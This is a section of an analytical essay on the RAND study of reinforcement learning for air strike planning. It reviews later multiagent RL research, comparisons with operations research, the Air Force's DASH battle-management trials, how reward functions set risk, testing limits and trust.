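Zhang and colleagues drew seven takeaways and two recommendations from their tests. The takeaways about learning collapse and PPO follow directly from the results. Most of the others are predictions, or warnings about problems that a small experiment couldn't settle, and later work is relevant to several of them.

### More aircraft, or the same aircraft elsewhere

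Zhang and colleagues' most optimistic prediction is that trained algorithms should cope "fairly easily" with changed numbers and locations. Elsewhere in the report, though, they write that adding an agent or a target means retraining the network.

Moving an aircraft changes only the values of a neural network's inputs, while adding one changes how many inputs there are. If four numbers describe each aircraft, three the SAM site and two the target, a network trained with one fighter takes nine numbers. A second aircraft adds four more, for which the network has no trained connections. Programmers can reserve spare inputs for aircraft that may join later, but they still have to train the network with those inputs filled.

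The claim about locations holds for the lone fighter but not for the fighter and decoy, whose success rate fell from 80 to 18 percent when their starting positions varied. The claim about numbers has no support if every addition requires retraining.

A more charitable reading is that retraining is easy because the same code can learn a new problem without anyone writing new tactics. That was roughly true in AFGYM, where simulated missions ran very fast. But a staff that learned of a second SAM site the evening before a strike, and had only a slower, more detailed simulator to train in, would probably not have time to retrain.

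The authors evidently saw the difficulty, since they recommended that future work concentrate on robust multiagent algorithms, which control several aircraft at once. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), one of many later papers on such algorithms, describes a system for teams of drones that fight other aircraft beyond visual range. The system represents the situation as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Neural networks that process graphs usually apply the same calculation to every link, so in principle they can accept another aircraft without having their inputs redesigned. The system also gives each drone a role and leaves the flying to a separate, lower level. Its teams won 87 percent of their simulated fights, and some of their joint tactics emerged in training. The researchers left larger groups to future work.

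Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also split the work into two levels, using aircraft of different types. Low-level policies learned to fly, and high-level policies learned to give tactical commands. The researchers found that this split improved both learning and combat performance. This is probably because a high-level policy makes fewer decisions. If a mission lasts 300 steps and the policy gives an order every 30, it gives only ten orders that could have caused a defeat.

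These results are encouraging for cooperation, the weaker part of the RAND experiment. But a win rate depends on how good the opponent is, so the 87 percent can't be compared with RAND's 18 percent.

*Brittle by Design?* (2026), a study of firefighting aircraft, comes closer to the RAND team's problem. It uses PPO to train a coordinator for a whole fleet. The same researchers' earlier studies used a small fleet of identical aircraft and a fire that always started in the same place. The new study uses a larger, mixed fleet and fires that start in different places, and it compares coordinators trained on one scenario with coordinators trained on many. This step is much like the one from RAND's 80 percent test to its 18 percent test, and it was still a research topic in October 2026.

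Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, list the field's persistent problems as including scalability, transfer to real aircraft, the amount of computing required, and robustness when the two sides are asymmetrical. A strike on a SAM site is highly asymmetrical, so good results in fights between similar aircraft may be weak evidence that a method would work for such a strike.

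### AI against conventional optimization

The lone fighter's 96 percent success rate doesn't show that RL plans better than older software would. Zhang returned to this question with three new co-authors in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024). The study used RAND's own modeling software to compare AI with operations research, the conventional mathematical optimization of a fully specified problem, for routing a single strike package into defended airspace. The AI typically did worse, but RAND's public summary gives no figures for the gap.

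The result did not surprise them, because OR is designed for well-posed problems in which everything relevant is known. The 2020 tests were problems of this kind, with fixed defenses and perfect information, so a conventional optimizer would probably have matched or beaten the network's score of 96 percent.

According to Scholl and colleagues, AI can do better than operations research (OR) when the situation keeps changing, for example when unexpected threats appear during a mission. An OR solution fits the situation as it was when the computation began. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new threat appears 100 km ahead of an aircraft flying 15 km a minute. If an optimizer needs ten minutes to find a solution, the aircraft is already 50 km past the threat when it finishes. A neural network that was trained before the mission can respond within a second, during which the aircraft flies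 250 meters.

How useful this speed is depends on how slow the alternative is, and on a small map A* can also find a new route in well under a second. A fast answer may also be bad if the new situation is unlike anything in training, and the 18 percent result is a reason to worry about that.

In their 2024 study, Scholl and colleagues therefore recommend that the Air Force use RL to reroute uncrewed aircraft as threats change, with operators reviewing the routes. Even a mediocre route helps if it arrives in seconds, because the staff can use the extra time to work out a better one by their usual methods. This is a much smaller job than helping to invent new ways of fighting, which was the aim of the 2020 report.

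They also want the Air Force to train AI specialists who understand mission planning in depth. People without that background may not recognize undesirable behavior, and then they can't write a reward function that prevents it. Anyone could see that the circling aircraft in the 2020 experiment were failing, but it is harder to spot a high-scoring plan that no experienced planner would accept.

### Faster plans: the DASH trials

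The main practical appeal of AI mission planning in 2020 was speed, since the most complex missions took many days to plan by hand. The most direct later evidence comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams build planning tools, and battle managers, the officers and airmen who direct aircraft during operations, work on simulated problems with and without the tools. The Air Force's accounts do not link these tools to RL or to the RAND study, so the trials are evidence about software-assisted planning in general.

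In DASH 2, held in July 2025, the task was to pick the best available weapon system for an identified target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the difference at 400-fold per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Col. John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the trials, said the machines made recommendations only 16 times faster. The two officers may have been measuring different things.

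The quality of the plans is harder to judge. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and that the errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. Both statements can be true, because people working under time pressure also make bad plans. About 70 percent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and Ohlund said fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

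Subtle errors become a bigger problem as the number of plans grows. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not, and someone who spent a minute checking each solution would need 100 hours. The tools ranked their solutions, so a battle manager would normally look only at the first few. The accuracy of those top-ranked solutions therefore matters most, and the 70 percent figure doesn't measure it.

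DASH 3, held in September 2025, involved a task much closer to mission planning. The tools had to generate whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account, reports that the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for plans made by people. The AI tools could produce a plan in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

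The gap between 97 and 48 percent is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary planning room. It compares the best of several tools with people in general, and Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans. Ohlund added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People forgot some of the roughly 20 pages of background that everyone received, while the best software retained all of it. The company whose tool scored 97 percent had also reworked all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that the tool could read them.

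The simulation also left out weather, and staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude had given weather as the example of what the DASH 2 tools got wrong, so leaving it out of the simulation may have removed one of the harder parts of the problem.

Even so, the result is impressive. Planners in a real war would also be under stress and working outside their specialties, so a tool that gave them mostly valid plans within a minute would be useful. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

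In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another matched weapons and other capabilities to it, and a third added the support they would need. The tools came from different teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley quotes Capt. Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could do five or six in that time with the tools. This is one officer's impression, and the Air Force was still analyzing the experiment's data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared.

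Sochia's figure of five or six is far below 400, but I find it more informative about what a staff would gain. If a tasking takes an hour and people spend ten minutes of it reading and deciding, software that did everything else instantly would make the work only six times faster.

Linking tools can also compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. At 97 percent each, the figure is 91 percent. Battle managers can catch mistakes between the steps, but checking uses some of the time the tools save.

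Another DASH round took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Henley's official U.S. Air Force account, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The account contains no figures for speed or viability. In it, Ohlund says the experiments are moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which people have to weigh trade-offs. Such problems are more realistic, but evaluators will find it harder to agree on which plans to count as valid.

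### Who sets the acceptable risk

A commander has to decide how much risk to accept, but the RAND planner had no setting for requesting a bolder or more cautious plan.

The reward function sets the level of risk instead. Suppose that reaching the target scores 1, losing the fighter costs c points and holding back scores 0. If an attack succeeds with probability p, its average score is

p − (1 − p)c

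which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the agent should attack whenever its chances are better than 50 percent. With c = 4 the threshold is 80 percent, and with c = 19 it is 95 percent. Whoever chooses c before training therefore decides how much risk the agent will take, and that may be a programmer who has never spoken to the commander.

To get a different threshold, the programmer has to change c and retrain the network. The programmer could instead make c one of the network's inputs and vary it during training, so that the commander can set it for each mission. Navabi and Osoba's quality score in the pursuit game was a similar setting, but their results matched the requested values only loosely.

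### Too few missions to test on

The shortage of real missions limits testing as well as training. A planner that fails on 1 percent of missions has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 missions without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, testers need about 300 successes in a row. No air force will fly 300 real strikes to test software, and simulated strikes show only how well the planner performs in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues therefore called for advances in verification as well as more exhaustive testing. Verification here would mean proving that an algorithm stays within certain limits without trying every case.

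They also couldn't say how much computing it would take to train dozens of aircraft against dozens of SAMs. Part of this is easy to estimate, since a simulator with 24 of each would have to track 576 pairs of aircraft and SAM sites, compared with two pairs in the decoy test. But they couldn't predict how many missions the agents would have to fly before they learned to work together.

Four years later, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) still saw this as a reason for caution in another RAND study, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*. They warned that RL needs more data for larger tasks, and that the Department of Defense may be unable to supply enough for anything but narrow uses. The department also struggles to hire and keep people with the right skills. Researchers have proposed solutions to many of the individual problems, but Bunch and colleagues found none that would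 solve all the problems a broad military application is likely to have. They recommended starting with smaller applications.

### Trust

Trust is another reason to start small. Bunch and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to rely on an RL system whose reasoning they can't follow, which may limit it to tasks people already do and can therefore judge. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command and control programs, similarly argues that operators can check the results of narrow uses because they have a fairly good idea of what those results should look like.

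This is sensible, but it conflicts with the RAND team's hope of finding new tactics, because experienced planners are least able to check plans that surprise them.

Participants in the DASH trials came to trust the tools by using them. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who had been skeptical, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. A two-week trial can show people that a tool is useful, but it is too short to reveal rare failures.

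The Air Force nevertheless wants to move faster. Its *DAF AI Strategy*, published in 2026, calls for a shift from "deliberate experimentation" to "enterprise-wide operationalization". This is hard to reconcile with Bunch and colleagues' advice to begin with narrow uses. That September, Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

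### Trying out ideas in wargames

Wargames seem a better place to use unproven planners, because a bad plan there kills no one. Wargaming is also closer to the RAND prototype's original purpose.

Frazer-Nash, a British engineering company, has built a proof of concept of this kind called Red Force Response. The company says the tool uses multi-agent RL to play the enemy in a wargame. It predicts the enemy's courses of action, looks for both new and strong ones, and helps users evaluate their own side's orders.

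The Air Force has similar plans. Its director of Studies and Analysis, Eliahu Niewood, said on November 30, 2026, that it is using AI tools to explore its own concepts of operations and courses of action and will use them to explore the enemy's too. Losey (2026) adds in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the service had asked industry a year earlier for systems in which AI agents represent every entity in the game.

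A wargame can still do harm if players learn the wrong lessons from it, and mishandling uncertainty is an obvious way for that to happen. AFGYM didn't model uncertainty at all. Niewood said the Air Force doesn't really know how to include the fog of war in its games, even for its own side. He thinks AI might help by imitating individual commanders and operators.
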